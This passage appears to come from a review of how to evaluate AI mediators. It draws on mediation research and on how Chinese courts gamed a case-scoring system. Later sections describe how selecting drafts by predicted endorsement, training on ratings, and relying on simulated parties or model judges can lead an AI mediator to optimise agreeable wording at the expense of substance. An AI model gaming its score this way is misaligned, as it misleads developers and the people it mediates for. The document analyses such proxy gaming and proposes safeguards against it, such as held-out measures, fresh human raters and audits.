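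The researchers rated the quality of each agreement by how far it solved the immediate problems. Quality was unrelated to compliance, improved relations or the absence of new problems. Clear and feasible agreements did no better on these outcomes. However, with 63 agreements, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.35 or larger, so it could have missed a modest benefit from better terms.

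The way people reached the agreement was a better guide to long-term success. When the two sides had worked on the problem together, complainants were more likely to say later that the relationship had improved. When respondents thought the mediation was fair and had brought out all the problems, complainants reported more success on every long-term measure. Because the respondent's view of the session predicted the complainant's report months later, the link can't come only from some people being more positive in interviews. Respondents often have to do most of what an agreement requires, which may explain why their view of the process mattered.

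These are still correlations, and milder disputes may make both cooperation and compliance easier. But joint problem solving is worth counting in an AI mediator's transcripts, especially since *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* also linked it to immediate success. An AI mediator that proposes a complete deal may get an agreement without any joint problem solving. Researchers could test whether this matters by randomly assigning disputes to a version that proposes a complete deal or one that first asks the parties for their own ideas.

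### Deals that depend on the mediator's influence

A mediator can also make an agreement fragile by giving people temporary reasons to accept it. Beardsley (2008) tested this idea on international crises from 1918 to 2001 in *Agreement without peace*. Beardsley argues that mediation helps the parties find and accept a settlement in the short run, but can also create artificial incentives. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement may be less durable than one they would have reached alone.

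A standard model of bargaining, which Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, sets out in a review of outside interventions in wars, helps explain how this could happen. Two sides, A and B, are dividing a prize worth R. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting costs them c_A and c_B. Both sides prefer peace to fighting if A's share of the prize is between these limits:

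p − c_A/R and p + c_B/R

If A has an even chance of winning and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize, both sides will accept a deal that gives A between 40 and 60 percent. If a mediator promises each side aid worth 15 percent of the prize for as long as it keeps the peace, the range widens to between 25 and 75 percent, and the two sides could sign a deal that gives A 30 percent. When the aid ends, A would do better to fight, because it expects 40 percent from fighting and gets only 30 percent from peace. A change in strength can have the same effect. If A's chance of winning rises to 75 percent, A will reject even an equal split, because fighting is now worth 65 percent.

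An AI mediator has no aid to offer, but the organisation running it may be able to pressure the parties. For example, an online marketplace could freeze a seller's account until a dispute closes. The seller might agree to refund the buyer in three instalments, get the account back and then stop paying. An evaluator should therefore check whether the parties have to keep their promises before or after the pressure ends.

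In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) reanalysed the evidence on crises and reached a different conclusion. Mediation that relied on rewards or threats was associated with greater stability than no mediation, but the association weakened over time and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Lighter forms of mediation were unrelated to stability.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The hazard rate is the risk that an agreement fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. The survival rate is the share of all agreements still in force. One mediator can do better on the hazard rate while another does better on the survival rate, as these invented figures show.

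| Year | Mediated: fail during the year | Unmediated: fail during the year | Mediated: still standing | Unmediated: still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 15% | 10% | 73% | 66% |
| 5 | 15% | 10% | 62% | 59% |
| 6 | 15% | 10% | 53% | 53% |

From the fourth year on, mediated agreements are more likely than unmediated ones to fail in any given year. But a larger share of mediated agreements remains in effect until the sixth year, because fewer of them failed early on.

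In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts that survival rates show the policy trade-offs more clearly and that lighter mediation did less for stability than the original analysis had suggested. But he argues that testing the theory requires changing hazard rates, and that almost all of the original implications still hold. Both sides find that the benefit of heavy-handed mediation fades. The survival rate is more useful for choosing a mediator, since a few extra years of peace have value even if the risk of renewed conflict rises later.

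Mediators tend to get the harder cases, which complicates both analyses. If countries call in a mediator only after their own talks have failed, their agreements may be fragile because of the conflict rather than the mediation. Rohner concludes that it has proven difficult to establish a causal effect of mediation in armed conflicts. The same problem arises in civil courts. Wissler left one set of comparisons out of the 2004 review because the mediated cases were more complex and harder to settle than the others.

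A mediator who settles more disputes can also lower the share of agreements that last, even without making any agreement worse. Suppose 50 of 100 pairs would agree without help, and 40 of those agreements would hold. With a mediator, those 50 pairs reach the same agreements, and 20 of the more difficult pairs also agree, but only eight of the 20 new agreements hold. The share that holds falls from 80 percent to 69 percent (48 of 70), although eight more disputes stay settled. Evaluators should also report lasting agreements as a share of all disputes, including those that ended without agreement.

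### Whether people pay what they agreed to pay

Small claims courts provide some of the best evidence that mediated agreements last. McEwen and Maiman (1984), in *Mediation in Small Claims Court*, studied contested claims of up to $800 in six courts in Maine. They interviewed people roughly four to eight weeks after the case and followed up on unpaid debts six to eighteen months after it. The table covers the 316 cases in which the defendant owed something.

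| How the case ended | Cases | Fully complied by first interview | Fully complied by follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated agreement | 114 | 72.8% | 80.7% |
| Agreement negotiated without a mediator | 29 | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| Trial after failed mediation | 36 | 55.6% | 61.1% |
| Trial only | 137 | 35.0% | 44.5% |

McEwen and Maiman think people feel more bound by a promise than by an order. They didn't assign people to procedures at random, but many people had no choice because a judge sent them to mediation or no mediator was available. Compliance was similar whether people had chosen mediation (82 percent) or felt they had to use it (78 percent), so willingness to mediate probably doesn't explain the gap in compliance.

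The negotiated agreements fit this explanation less well. Those defendants had also consented, yet they complied in full only slightly more often than defendants who went to trial. They were more likely to pay at least something (86 percent against 65 percent), but there were only 29 of them.

Compliance with mediated agreements may also be higher because some defendants already accept that they owe money. In *The Small Claims Court* (1984), a study of an Ontario court, Vidmar attributes part of the higher compliance to this. For example, a defendant facing a $750 claim might admit owing $500 and dispute only the rest. Such cases were more likely to settle through mediation than cases in which the defendant denied owing anything, so mediation might have had a better payment record partly because the defendants who settled were readier to pay.

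McEwen and Maiman (1986), in *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics for Outcome*, replied by dividing Vidmar's cases according to whether the defendant had admitted part of the debt. Among defendants who had, 93 percent paid at least something after mediation and 84 percent after trial. Among those who had denied the debt, the figures were 100 and 48 percent. Admitted debts may therefore not explain the whole difference between mediation and trial, but the 100 percent comes from only eight mediated cases.

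In new figures from Maine, 84 percent of defendants who paid something in mediated cases did so voluntarily, before the plaintiff took further legal action, compared with 51 percent after trials.

Vidmar (1987), in *Assessing the Effects of Case Characteristics and Settlement Forum on Dispute Outcomes*, conceded that neither set of data could settle the question of compliance, but suggested another possible cause. In the 204 mediation hearings the research team observed, defendants who owed money received hints, some blunt, that they needed to pay and could face sanctions. In 73 trials, the judges never discussed payment. If Vidmar is right, a judge who spent two minutes on how and when the defendant would pay might achieve some of what Maine's mediators did.

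*Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995), a later study in the Boston area, found almost no gap in payment rates, with 62 percent of defendants paying in full after mediation and 60 percent after a trial without mediation. Compliance was unrelated to whether the defendant had admitted part of the debt or thought the outcome was fair. Wissler interviewed people only six to twelve weeks after the court date and counted only payments made before further court action, which may partly explain why the results differed from those in Maine.

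Most studies found an effect in the same direction as Maine's. In Wissler's 2004 review, most small claims studies with a comparison group found better compliance after mediation than after trial, and the Canadian meta-analysis found an average effect of +0.16 on reported compliance. Mediated agreements probably do get paid somewhat more often, but Maine's near-doubling is a poor guide for new programmes. Payment also doesn't always end the dispute. Two studies in Wissler's review asked people whether their dispute was really settled, and found no difference between mediation and trial.

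The Boston results also show how compliance rates can mislead. Defendants with instalment plans were more likely to have paid something but less likely to have paid in full. Mediated agreements included payment arrangements more often than trial awards did, and a debt payable over six months is not yet due in full when the defendant is interviewed after eight weeks. It is therefore better to ask whether the defendant has paid everything due so far.

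Defendants also tended to pay a larger share when they owed less, so a mediator could raise compliance by persuading claimants to accept less. Suppose judges award tenants £800 and 60 percent of landlords pay, so the tenants receive £480 on average. If the tenants instead settle for £400 and 90 percent of landlords pay, they receive £360 on average. More landlords pay under the settlements, but the tenants end up with less money, although this comparison ignores the cost of a hearing and the risk of losing. Evaluators should report how much money people received as well as how many agreements were kept.

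### Custody agreements after 12 years

Counting how often people change an agreement can also be misleading. Emery and colleagues (2001), in *Child Custody Mediation and Litigation*, followed separated parents for 12 years after random assignment to mediation or the usual legal process. The mediation was free, combined problem solving with a therapeutic approach, and took only about six hours on average.

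Over the 12 years, parents in the mediation group changed their arrangements an average of 1.4 times, compared with 0.3 times in the other group. Counting every change as a failure would make mediation look nearly five times worse, even though parents who lived apart from their children saw them more often in the mediation group. Thirty percent of these parents saw their children at least weekly, compared with 9 percent in the other group, and 15 percent had seen them once or not at all in the past year, compared with 39 percent.

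Parents who lived apart from their children were also more involved in decisions about them if they had mediated. Emery and colleagues found that this involvement did not increase conflict between the parents. Satisfaction fell in both groups but stayed higher among parents who had mediated, particularly fathers. The mental health of parents and children did not differ between the groups.

Many of the changes were probably signs that the parents could still cooperate, because a plan that suits a three-year-old will rarely suit a teenager. In teaching slides on the website Effective Child Therapy, Emery describes returning to mediation as good and advises people to expect and welcome change. Mediation hasn't failed when two parents agree to move a handover from Friday to Saturday, so an evaluator should record whether both sides wanted a change or one side had to go to court to get it.

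Random assignment makes this better evidence than most, but the study had only roughly 25 families in each group, so the gap in weekly contact is about eight families versus two. Dillon and Emery (1996), in *Divorce Mediation and Resolution of Child Custody Disputes*, had reported similar differences in contact and involvement after nine years, also from a small sample. We don't know whether an AI mediator would have the same effect, especially one that leaves out the therapeutic part.

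### What people's feelings about a negotiation predict

People's immediate reactions can be informative if evaluators ask about more than the terms. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) surveyed people about their job offer negotiations and again a year later. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and were less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these.

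A good employer might cause both a pleasant negotiation and a satisfied employee, so this correlation doesn't prove that the negotiation mattered. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) studied two rounds of negotiation. People who felt better after the first round got better objective results in the second, both individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results. They were also keener to negotiate with the same person again. Their economic results in the first round did not predict this keenness.

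These findings fit those of Pruitt and colleagues, where people's experience of the process also predicted more than the terms did. In small claims cases, however, neither Vidmar nor Wissler found a significant link between how fair people thought the process was and whether defendants paid. One likely reason is that about 88 percent of the Ontario cases involved strangers or people who had only one kind of dealing with each other. Someone who will never see the other side again has less reason to protect the relationship. Some defendants may also lack the money to pay.

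An evaluator of an AI mediator should ask people when the mediation ends how fair the process was to them and whether they would deal with the other person again. The answers can help predict what will happen between neighbours or colleagues, but they can't replace checking whether a stranger paid a debt.

### When to follow up, and what to do about dropout

None of this evidence comes from AI mediators, and the main experiments with them add little about whether agreements last. Tessler and colleagues saw their representative group over three weekly sessions, which is too short to show whether a change of opinion lasts for months. Hale and Gratch had no refunds to track because the jersey dispute was invented. Studies with simulated parties can't test whether agreements last either, because a language model playing a debtor has no real payments to make.

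When to follow up depends on what people promised. A sensible schedule is to check soon after the first payment or action is due, again at six months, and once more after a year if the parties still deal with each other. In Maine, full compliance was eight to ten points higher at the later follow-up after both mediation and trial, so the gap between them hardly changed. An early check may be enough to compare mediators that handle simple debts, but it would be too early for custody arrangements or for deals that depend on an incentive lasting several years.

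Software makes follow-up easy, but a message asking "Have you paid?" also reminds people to pay. If only the AI mediator's users receive it, their agreements may last longer because of the message. The comparison group should get the same questions on the same dates, preferably from someone other than the mediator. It is best to ask both sides, since each might remember events in their own favour. In Maine, the plaintiff's and defendant's accounts of compliance matched in 91 percent of the cases where the researchers had both.

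Many people will not answer when an evaluator asks whether their agreement has held. Suppose mediators A and B each have 100 agreements. The evaluator reaches the parties to 60 of A's, of which 48 have held, and the parties to 80 of B's, of which 56 have held. Among the agreements the evaluator could check, A's success rate is 80 percent and B's is 70 percent. But A's true rate could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the other 40 agreements held, to 88 percent, if all of them did. B's could be anywhere from 56 to 76 percent. The ranges overlap, so these data alone can't show which mediator's agreements hold more often.

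Response rates can also differ between the groups. In the Boston study, Wissler interviewed 60 percent of people whose cases had settled in mediation, but 36 percent of those who had gone straight to trial in two of the courts and 16 percent in the other two. Wissler thinks the different ways of asking for consent explain most of the difference. Missing answers could bias the results in either direction, because defendants who have paid and plaintiffs who are angry that they haven't been paid may both be more willing to talk.

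One remedy is to choose a random sample of the people who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them. Personal contact helps too. The Maine researchers did most of their interviews in person and reached at least one party in 97 percent of cases.

Researchers can use court records to check whether agreements last without needing replies from participants. Flynn and Kirgis (2025), in *Mediating in Courts*, use public records from 2019 to 2023 to study compliance with mediated agreements in a Montana court. But records can miss people who were never paid and decided that another claim wasn't worth the trouble, so the absence of a further claim is only weak evidence that an agreement held.

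### Statements with no terms to carry out

If a consensus statement contains no promises that members could later break, the evaluator can test whether agreement lasts by asking them to rate the same text again after one month and after six, without showing them their earlier ratings. Group averages can hide changes in individual support, so the evaluator also needs to compare each member's ratings over time. For example, if 80 of 100 people endorse a statement on each of two dates, 15 may have dropped their support while 15 others began to support it. In that case, only 65 people endorsed it both times, which is 81 percent of the original supporters.

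Some ratings will change just because people answer inconsistently. Asking a random part of the group to rate the statement again after a day or two helps estimate how much of the later change is noise. Events can also change opinions. If a child is hurt outside a school, support for a lower speed limit may rise regardless of who wrote the statement. Groups randomly assigned to a human mediator, or to reading one another's opinions without a statement, would show how much opinions change without AI mediation.

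Evaluators should let people who withdraw support explain why. New accident figures, for example, are a good reason to change position, but a reply such as "I never really agreed with it" is evidence that the original rating overstated support. Evaluators can also ask members whether they would still let the group present the statement as its position, and whether they have defended it to anyone who disagreed.

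If the group wrote the statement for a council, the evaluator should find out what the council did with it. A council can ignore a good statement for lack of money, so inaction isn't necessarily the mediator's fault. Objections are more worrying if they come from group members who endorsed the text and then see the council start to act on it. Lasting support also means less when the statement is vague, since people could keep endorsing "Roads near schools should be safe" whatever the council did.

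## What happens when the score becomes a target

Mediators rewarded only for reaching agreements may learn to produce vague, forced or short-lived ones. China's courts had this problem with human mediators nationwide.

In China, the judge who will decide a civil case can also mediate it at any point before judgment. *Beyond law and politics* (Fan, 2023) describes how official policy turned back towards mediation from 2003, after two decades in which the courts had concentrated on formal trials. The leadership believed that mediation helped keep society stable. *China's Turn Against Law* (Minzner, 2011) argues that the main aim was to suppress conflicts and keep citizens' petitions from reaching central officials, and that the authorities toughened career and financial incentives as a result.

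### How China scored its courts

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, began testing the Case Quality Assessment System in 2008 and formally introduced it in 2011. The system combined 31 measures into a total score for each court, and some provinces ranked their courts. Court managers also scored individual judges. The results affected promotions and year-end bonuses, which could be as large as a judge's base salary.

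*An Uphill Battle* (2016), an article critical of the system, gives the national weights. The mediation rate contributed only 2.4 percent of the total score (8 percent of one of three sub-scores, which was weighted at 30 percent). The withdrawal rate, for cases that plaintiffs dropped, contributed another 1.8 percent. Two measures of how often higher courts overturned or reopened judgments contributed 16 percent. Nobody can appeal a mediated settlement, so a judge who mediated a case also avoided the risk of a reversal, and this indirect incentive to mediate may have been stronger than the direct one.

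Wang's *People's Congress Representatives Criticize SPC's Mediation Policy* reports that the share of first-instance civil cases ending in mediation or withdrawal rose from 61.98 percent in 2009 to 65.29 percent in 2010 and 67.3 percent in 2011. These figures don't show how many disputes were settled, because a plaintiff might withdraw after reaching a deal or after giving up.

Official figures are also easy to confuse. *Mediating Judges in China and the Netherlands* (Li and Verschoof, 2017) reports that 63.1 percent of these cases ended in a mediation agreement in 2013. That figure probably includes withdrawals, since Fan's chart of official data on mediation alone stays below 50 percent.

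### How courts raised the rate

The best evidence of gaming comes from inside the courts. In 2012, the managers of a busy court in a wealthy coastal city explained the scoring to their judges in an internal newsletter. In their province, the mediation rate counted for 12 percent of the score and the withdrawal rate for only 5 percent. The managers told judges that if parties settled privately and asked to withdraw a case, they should try their best to have the parties close it as a court mediation instead.

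Suppose a court has 100 cases, of which 40 end in mediation and 25 in withdrawal. If it relabels 15 of the withdrawals as mediations, its mediation rate rises from 40 to 55 percent, although it has settled no more disputes. The combined rate stays at 65 percent, so relabeling can't explain the national rise, which was in the combined rate.

Some courts also exploited a rule that gave more credit for mediating complicated cases, which a panel hears, than for simple ones, which a single judge hears. They started most cases under the simple procedure and moved a case to the panel procedure once it was about to settle, when the parties least needed a panel.

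Xin (2013), in *Much Cry and Little Wool*, studied a court in north-west China, called W Court, during two periods of fieldwork in 2012. The court above it wanted 80 percent of civil cases to end in mediation or withdrawal. W Court paid a judge 120 yuan for closing a case by judgment, 180 for closing it by mediation, and 220 if the parties also carried out the agreement immediately. Judges handled about 100 cases a year, and a new judge's salary was about 1,500 yuan a month. A judge who closed every case by mediation instead of judgment would have earned about 6,000 yuan more a year, or four months' starting salary.

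Xin saw how a withdrawal could count as a success without resolving anything. A man whose divorce claim had failed sued again a few days before the law allowed him to, and the court registered the case anyway. After discussing it, the judges told him to drop the case and wait another six months. The court had closed a case and improved its combined rate, but the man still wanted a divorce.

W Court told the court above it that its mediation rate for family cases averaged 80.8 percent in 2011 and 2012. Xin calculated the rate from individual judges' workload records and got 69.5 percent for one of the court's tribunals and 57.6 percent for another. The official figure looks inflated, but the two sets of figures may define the rate differently, for example if only the official one includes withdrawals. Courts also couldn't report whatever they liked, since about half of the rates that Xin collected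 from 13 courts in the same city fell short of the 80 percent target.

*Understanding China's Court Mediation Surge* (Li, Kocken and van Rooij, 2018), based on long fieldwork at a court in central China, found that the court used its discretion to raise its overall mediation rate as much as it could at the lowest cost and risk to itself. This undermined the policy's aims and diverted scarce resources to unnecessary mediation, some of it far from any courtroom. *In the Name of Mediation* (Li, 2015), a thesis based on fieldwork in two courts, found that "mediation" had become an umbrella term for activities quite different from those the policy was meant to encourage.

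Fan interviewed 29 judges and three officials and found that the judges' choices also reflected their experience, their sympathy for the parties and their own ideas of fairness. Many of the judges would presumably have mediated some of the same cases without a target, so it would be wrong to treat every mediated case from these years as gamed.

### Pressure on the parties

There is less direct evidence that judges forced people to settle. Wang reports complaints by members of China's legislature, one of whom said that some courts were aiming for a mediation rate of 100 percent. Wang also mentions a judge who was willing to kneel and beg a party to settle. *An Uphill Battle* reports that the judiciary tolerated coercive tactics as a "necessary evil", but relies mainly on an analysis of incentives and anonymous interviews. These accounts make it plausible that judges pressured parties, but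 they don't show how common this was.

Li and Verschoof provide more systematic evidence by comparing 49 labour cases in two Chinese courts with 100 civil cases in the Netherlands, where judges also encourage settlement. The judges used similar techniques, but the Dutch litigants were generally satisfied and the Chinese litigants less so. Mediation also reduced the Chinese litigants' trust in the fairness of the trial that would follow if it failed. The researchers attribute the difference to the courts' environment, the judges' motives and how they mediated. But the types of case also differed, and whatever the judge does, a sacked worker may leave court unhappier than a business owner with an unpaid invoice.

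In theory, a Chinese litigant can have a mediated agreement reopened by proving it was not voluntary. Li and Verschoof found that this almost never happened, because courts had the parties confirm their willingness in writing or on video when they signed. A person who feels unable to refuse a deal may also feel unable to refuse to confirm it, as in the Mijos' case in Hawaii.

One of Xin's cases shows how hard a judge might work for a settlement. Two divorcing parents each refused custody of their 18-month-old daughter. To find out how far they would compromise, the judge suggested that they put her up for adoption, and the father immediately offered more money if the mother took her. The judge tried mediation before the trial, at its start and again afterwards, and the case eventually counted as mediated. Xin thinks the child's rights became secondary to reaching a settlement.

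### Whether people received what they were owed

A court's record of a mediated agreement doesn't show whether anyone paid. W Court's extra 40 yuan for immediate performance was a sensible attempt to reward a better outcome, but a judge could also earn it by persuading the creditor to accept less. If a debtor owes 10,000 yuan and the creditor accepts 6,000 immediately, the judge earns 220 yuan, compared with 120 for a judgment for the full amount, even if the creditor later collects all of it.

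*An Uphill Battle* describes similar pressure after a judgment. The scoring system rewarded courts for enforcing judgments fully and quickly, and a court could close the file if the parties agreed to a smaller payment. A creditor with a judgment for 2 million yuan might accept 1 million for fear of getting nothing. Debtors could exploit this by delaying until the court pressed the creditor to accept less. This example concerns court judgments, so it doesn't show how often people broke mediated agreements. Li, Kocken and van Rooij cite a 2012 report from a local court on the difficulty of enforcing mediated agreements, but one court's experience can't establish a national rate.

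### After the rankings ended

The national score rose almost every year and dipped only slightly in 2014. The Supreme People's Court nevertheless stopped assessing and ranking the provincial high courts that December, partly because lower courts had asked it to. It had also complained that courts were treating the numbers as more real than the work they described.

Policy had already begun to favour trials again. In Fan's data, which run to 2020, the share of first-instance civil cases ending in mediation fell after 2014 and the share ending in judgment rose. This suggests that the earlier figures depended heavily on what the authorities wanted, although the mix of cases was also changing. Judges interviewed after the system ended said little had changed in practice, because their superiors still pushed them to close cases. In many courts, judges with overdue cases now got a flashing reminder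 on their computer screens.

Mediation is expanding again in China. *Chinese courts boost pretrial mediation, resolve 4.32 million disputes in 2025* (Cao, 2026) reports a top court official's statement that courts give priority to litigants' preferences. In *Why Mediation, Why China?*, Xiong (2025) regards mediation as one of the main ways Chinese law takes practical form, and cites a reported rate above 60 percent in Shanghai's courts. The 4.32 million disputes resolved in 2025 can't be compared with the 67.3 percent of 2011, because pretrial mediation happens before a lawsuit begins.

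The top court's stated aims have also broadened. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Mediation and Other Policy Signaling in the China International Commercial Court* (2026) notes that "resolving the substance of disputes" has been the court's policy for some time. China Daily (2026) reports rules requiring courts to give guidance on mediators' qualifications and provide legal training. Better training could improve mediation, but the headline figures still count disputes resolved and can't show whether people agreed freely or were paid.

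### How choosing the best draft can make it worse

An AI mediator can come to favour whatever raises its score, even though it has no salary or career and can't decide the case if mediation fails. The simplest way this happens is through selection. Any system that generates many drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted endorsement optimises the proxy every time it runs, even if nobody trained it to. The Habermas Machine, for instance, drafts 16 statements and uses predicted rankings to pick one.

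Whether this helps depends on what the prediction responds to. Suppose a draft's predicted endorsement is the sum of its substance (how much it would help the group decide something) and how agreeable its wording is. Substance has a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution and the system picks the best of 16 independent drafts, the winner's expected substance, compared with an average draft, is:

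gain in substance = 1.77 × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the wording and ρ is its correlation with substance. The 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Winner compared with an average draft | Wording has variance 1 and is unrelated to substance | Wording has variance 4 and correlates with substance at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
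| Predicted endorsement | +2.50 | +2.85 |
| Agreeable wording | +1.25 | +3.07 |
| Substance | +1.25 | −0.22 |

In the first case, selection works well, and half of the improvement is in substance. In the second, drafts vary more in wording than in substance, and the drafts with the most substance tend to sound the least agreeable. For example, a 20 mph limit sounds less agreeable than "safer roads". The selected draft has slightly less substance than a draft picked at random, but a developer who looks only at predicted endorsement will think the second system has improved more.

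Choosing from more drafts increases both the gain and the loss. With 1,000 drafts, the gain in the first case rises to about 2.3 and the loss in the second to about 0.4.

The variances and correlation in this example are illustrative, and nobody has shown that an AI mediator's drafts have them. Drafts from one model also tend to resemble one another, so selecting among them has less effect. Still, the example shows that picking the highest-scoring draft can lower quality even when the score contains no error about substance. With a correlation of −0.6, this happens once wording varies more than about 1.7 times as much as substance.

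Asking real people to choose between the final drafts, as the Habermas Machine does, guards against some bad predictions. But people can choose only from drafts selected using the model's predictions, and they may like agreeable wording as much as the model predicts.

If a developer turns off selection, the average draft goes back to what it was before, but retraining the drafting model to imitate its winners builds the preference into the model and changes the average draft it produces. In the second case above, the average draft would lose about 0.22 of a standard deviation of substance after one round of retraining and 0.44 after two, provided the drafts stayed equally varied. Training on people's ratings can have the same effect without explicit selection, because it makes whatever people rate highly more likely.

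This kind of drift would also be harder to investigate than the gaming in China. The coastal court's managers wrote down their advice to relabel cases, and researchers later read it. Some of the students who tried to maximise predicted support in Agora could explain their tactics to an interviewer. With this kind of drift, a developer may see only that ratings went up. During reinforcement learning, the success rate of ProMediConv's mediator rose much faster than its simulated parties' movement, but this gap raised suspicion only because the developers had kept a second measure.

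### Simulated parties and model judges

Developers often replace the human participants as well, since simulated ones cost little and never get tired. A real participant's endorsement is already a proxy for quality, and a simulated participant's endorsement is a proxy for that endorsement. If real endorsement correlates at 0.7 with quality, simulated endorsement correlates at 0.6 with real endorsement, and the errors are unrelated, then simulated endorsement correlates at only 0.42 with quality.

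*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* describes a simulator built from 330 civil disputes that China's Supreme People's Court had published. It measures four outcomes:

- Success is the share of disputes in which every simulated party chooses "accept" over "uncertain" or "reject".
- Satisfaction is the parties' own rating of the outcome, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.
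- Consensus is a language model's judgement of how far the parties converged on the main issues, on the same scale.
- Litigation risk is a language model's estimate of how likely the dispute is to end up in court, also on that scale.

Having four measures is useful because one can improve when another doesn't. With ordinary instructions, the simulated parties reached 82 percent success and an average satisfaction of 55. When the researchers told every party to put the others' interests first, success rose to 97 percent, consensus rose from 71 to 76 and litigation risk fell from 24 to 17, but satisfaction was 53. Telling them instead to look for a solution that met everyone's needs produced 99 percent success and a satisfaction of 61. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see almost no difference between parties giving in and parties solving the problem.

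The researchers call consensus and litigation risk "objective" measures, but both come from a model reading a conversation between models. They checked the model judge against the majority view of three legal experts on 50 cases per measure. Kappa was 0.67 for litigation risk, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts' agreement with one another on satisfaction was similarly low, at 0.34. Even the litigation risk figure shows only that the model's forecasts resembled the experts', because simulated parties can't go to court and so neither set of forecasts can be tested against real outcomes.

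The simulated parties may also be easier to mediate than real ones. Mediation is confidential, so legal experts wrote reconstructions of 20 real disputes, and other experts compared these with simulated versions. The second group rated the two versions equally good in most respects, but they thought the parties communicated more effectively in the simulation in half the disputes, and in the reconstruction in only one. This counts as a success for the simulator even though real disputants often need a mediator because they communicate badly.

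### How well models stand in for people

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares groups of language models with members of 12 real citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question. Each of the 1,980 runs used five copies of one leading model from late 2025 or five different ones. The models started out only about a third as far apart as the people. People's views moved closer together during discussion, while the models' views stayed about as far apart or drifted slightly further.

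An AI mediator tested on such groups would start with much less disagreement to resolve. Assigning each model a personality based on real survey answers doesn't solve this. In a pilot with 60 discussions, the personalities pushed the models further apart than real people (27.7, compared with an average of 18.8 for people on the same scale) and didn't make their reasoning more consistent.

Flechtner also argues that models predict people's preferences poorly, which would undermine any system that selects statements by predicted endorsement. The evidence is indirect and comes from a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which gave the surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 models and compared their answters with those of 526 participants. The models averaged 0.18 on a measure of consistent reasoning and the people 0.34, although 31 of the models did about as well as people on average. The models gave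 their own answers, without training on the task or access to what participants had said in the discussions. The Habermas Machine's reward model has an easier task, since it takes a particular person's opinion as input and was trained on other people's ratings. Flechtner's evidence is a good reason to check the reward model's accuracy, but doesn't show that it is inaccurate.

### Measuring shared reasoning instead of approval

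That measure of consistency, the Deliberative Reason Index, is an alternative to endorsement ratings. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, the analyst calculates how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate (ρ_C) and how strongly their policy rankings correlate (ρ_P). The index for the group is:

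DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs

A score of 1 means that people agree about policies to the same degree as they agree about the reasons. Two residents who correlate at −0.6 on considerations and −0.5 on policies disagree about nearly everything, but their index is 0.8 because their disagreement about speed cameras follows from their different concerns. Two others, who correlate at −0.4 on considerations and 0.6 on policies, have an index of −1 because they want the same thing for conflicting reasons.

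Measuring the index before and after a session could help show whether the Habermas Machine's participants worked out how their reasons related to one another's or the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. Flechtner argues that endorsement rankings can't distinguish these explanations, but doesn't claim that the machine's results are wrong.

An automated score of how respectfully and thoroughly a group argues also didn't distinguish the model groups from a human reference group, giving them 2.94 and 2.98 out of 4. But the index rose by 0.10 in the human assemblies and by only 0.03 in the model groups, even when the models' instructions spelled out the standards of good deliberation.

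But the index isn't a neutral measure of quality, because it would give a low score to Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. A council deciding on a crossing may not care whether residents share a rationale, and respecting their different rationales may be the fairest way to reach a decision. The index suits a citizens' assembly that wants to improve collective reasoning better than it suits a mediator trying to end a dispute. It also takes longer to administer than one question about agreement. A developer could optimise for it too, for example by giving every participant the same list of which reasons support which policy.

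### Safeguards and what they cost

Adding more measures to the score is not enough, and at least one measure has to stay outside it. The designers of the Chinese system included 31 measures so that courts would have to perform well in all areas, but judges still found easy ways to raise the total.

A held-out measure is one that developers never use to train a system or select its outputs. For consensus statements, one such measure might be whether two independent readers agree on what a statement rules out. If endorsement rises from one version of the system to the next while the readers' agreement falls, the system has probably learned to write vaguer statements.

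Developers can't use a held-out measure to improve an AI mediator without making the measure less reliable. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions, chance moves each score by about two points, and they release the version that scores highest. Its score will be almost four points too high, on average, through luck. They should test that version again on new cases, and eventually replace the held-out measure with another.

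Human raters whose opinions played no part in training can show how far a predicted or simulated score has drifted from real people's views. A developer needs them for only a sample of cases. Suppose simulated participants accept 84 percent of 10,000 statements. The developer shows a random 200 of those statements to real groups, who accept 71 percent, while the simulated participants accept 84 percent of the same 200. A better estimate of real acceptance for the full set is therefore 71 percent, with a margin of about six points either way if real and simulated participants disagree on a fifth of the statements. If the gap was five points before the last round of training and is 13 now, that training has probably taught the system to produce more statements that simulated participants accept but real people reject.

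Recruiting new raters for every release costs money and takes longer than running a simulation overnight. New raters also can't correct a weakness they share with the original raters. If most people like pleasant generalities, for example, the new raters will too.

Audits can focus on the highest-scoring outputs, where selection does the most damage. An evaluator mixes statements that won on predicted endorsement with random drafts on the same questions, hides which is which, and asks people to judge their substance. Reading a few dozen statements may be enough to spot a crude trick, such as flattering every participant, but detecting a small average loss takes many more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss of 0.22 in the worked example, auditors would need about 330 winning statements and 330 random drafts, even if they judged each one perfectly.

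An audit can also clear a mediator with a bad score. The coastal court examined 200 cases that had exceeded the legal time limit, all of which counted as failures under the scoring system. Almost half had legitimate reasons and had followed the proper procedure, and only 6 percent had no legitimate reason. Similarly, someone has to read the conversations of an AI mediator with many impasses, because it may have been right to let people walk away.

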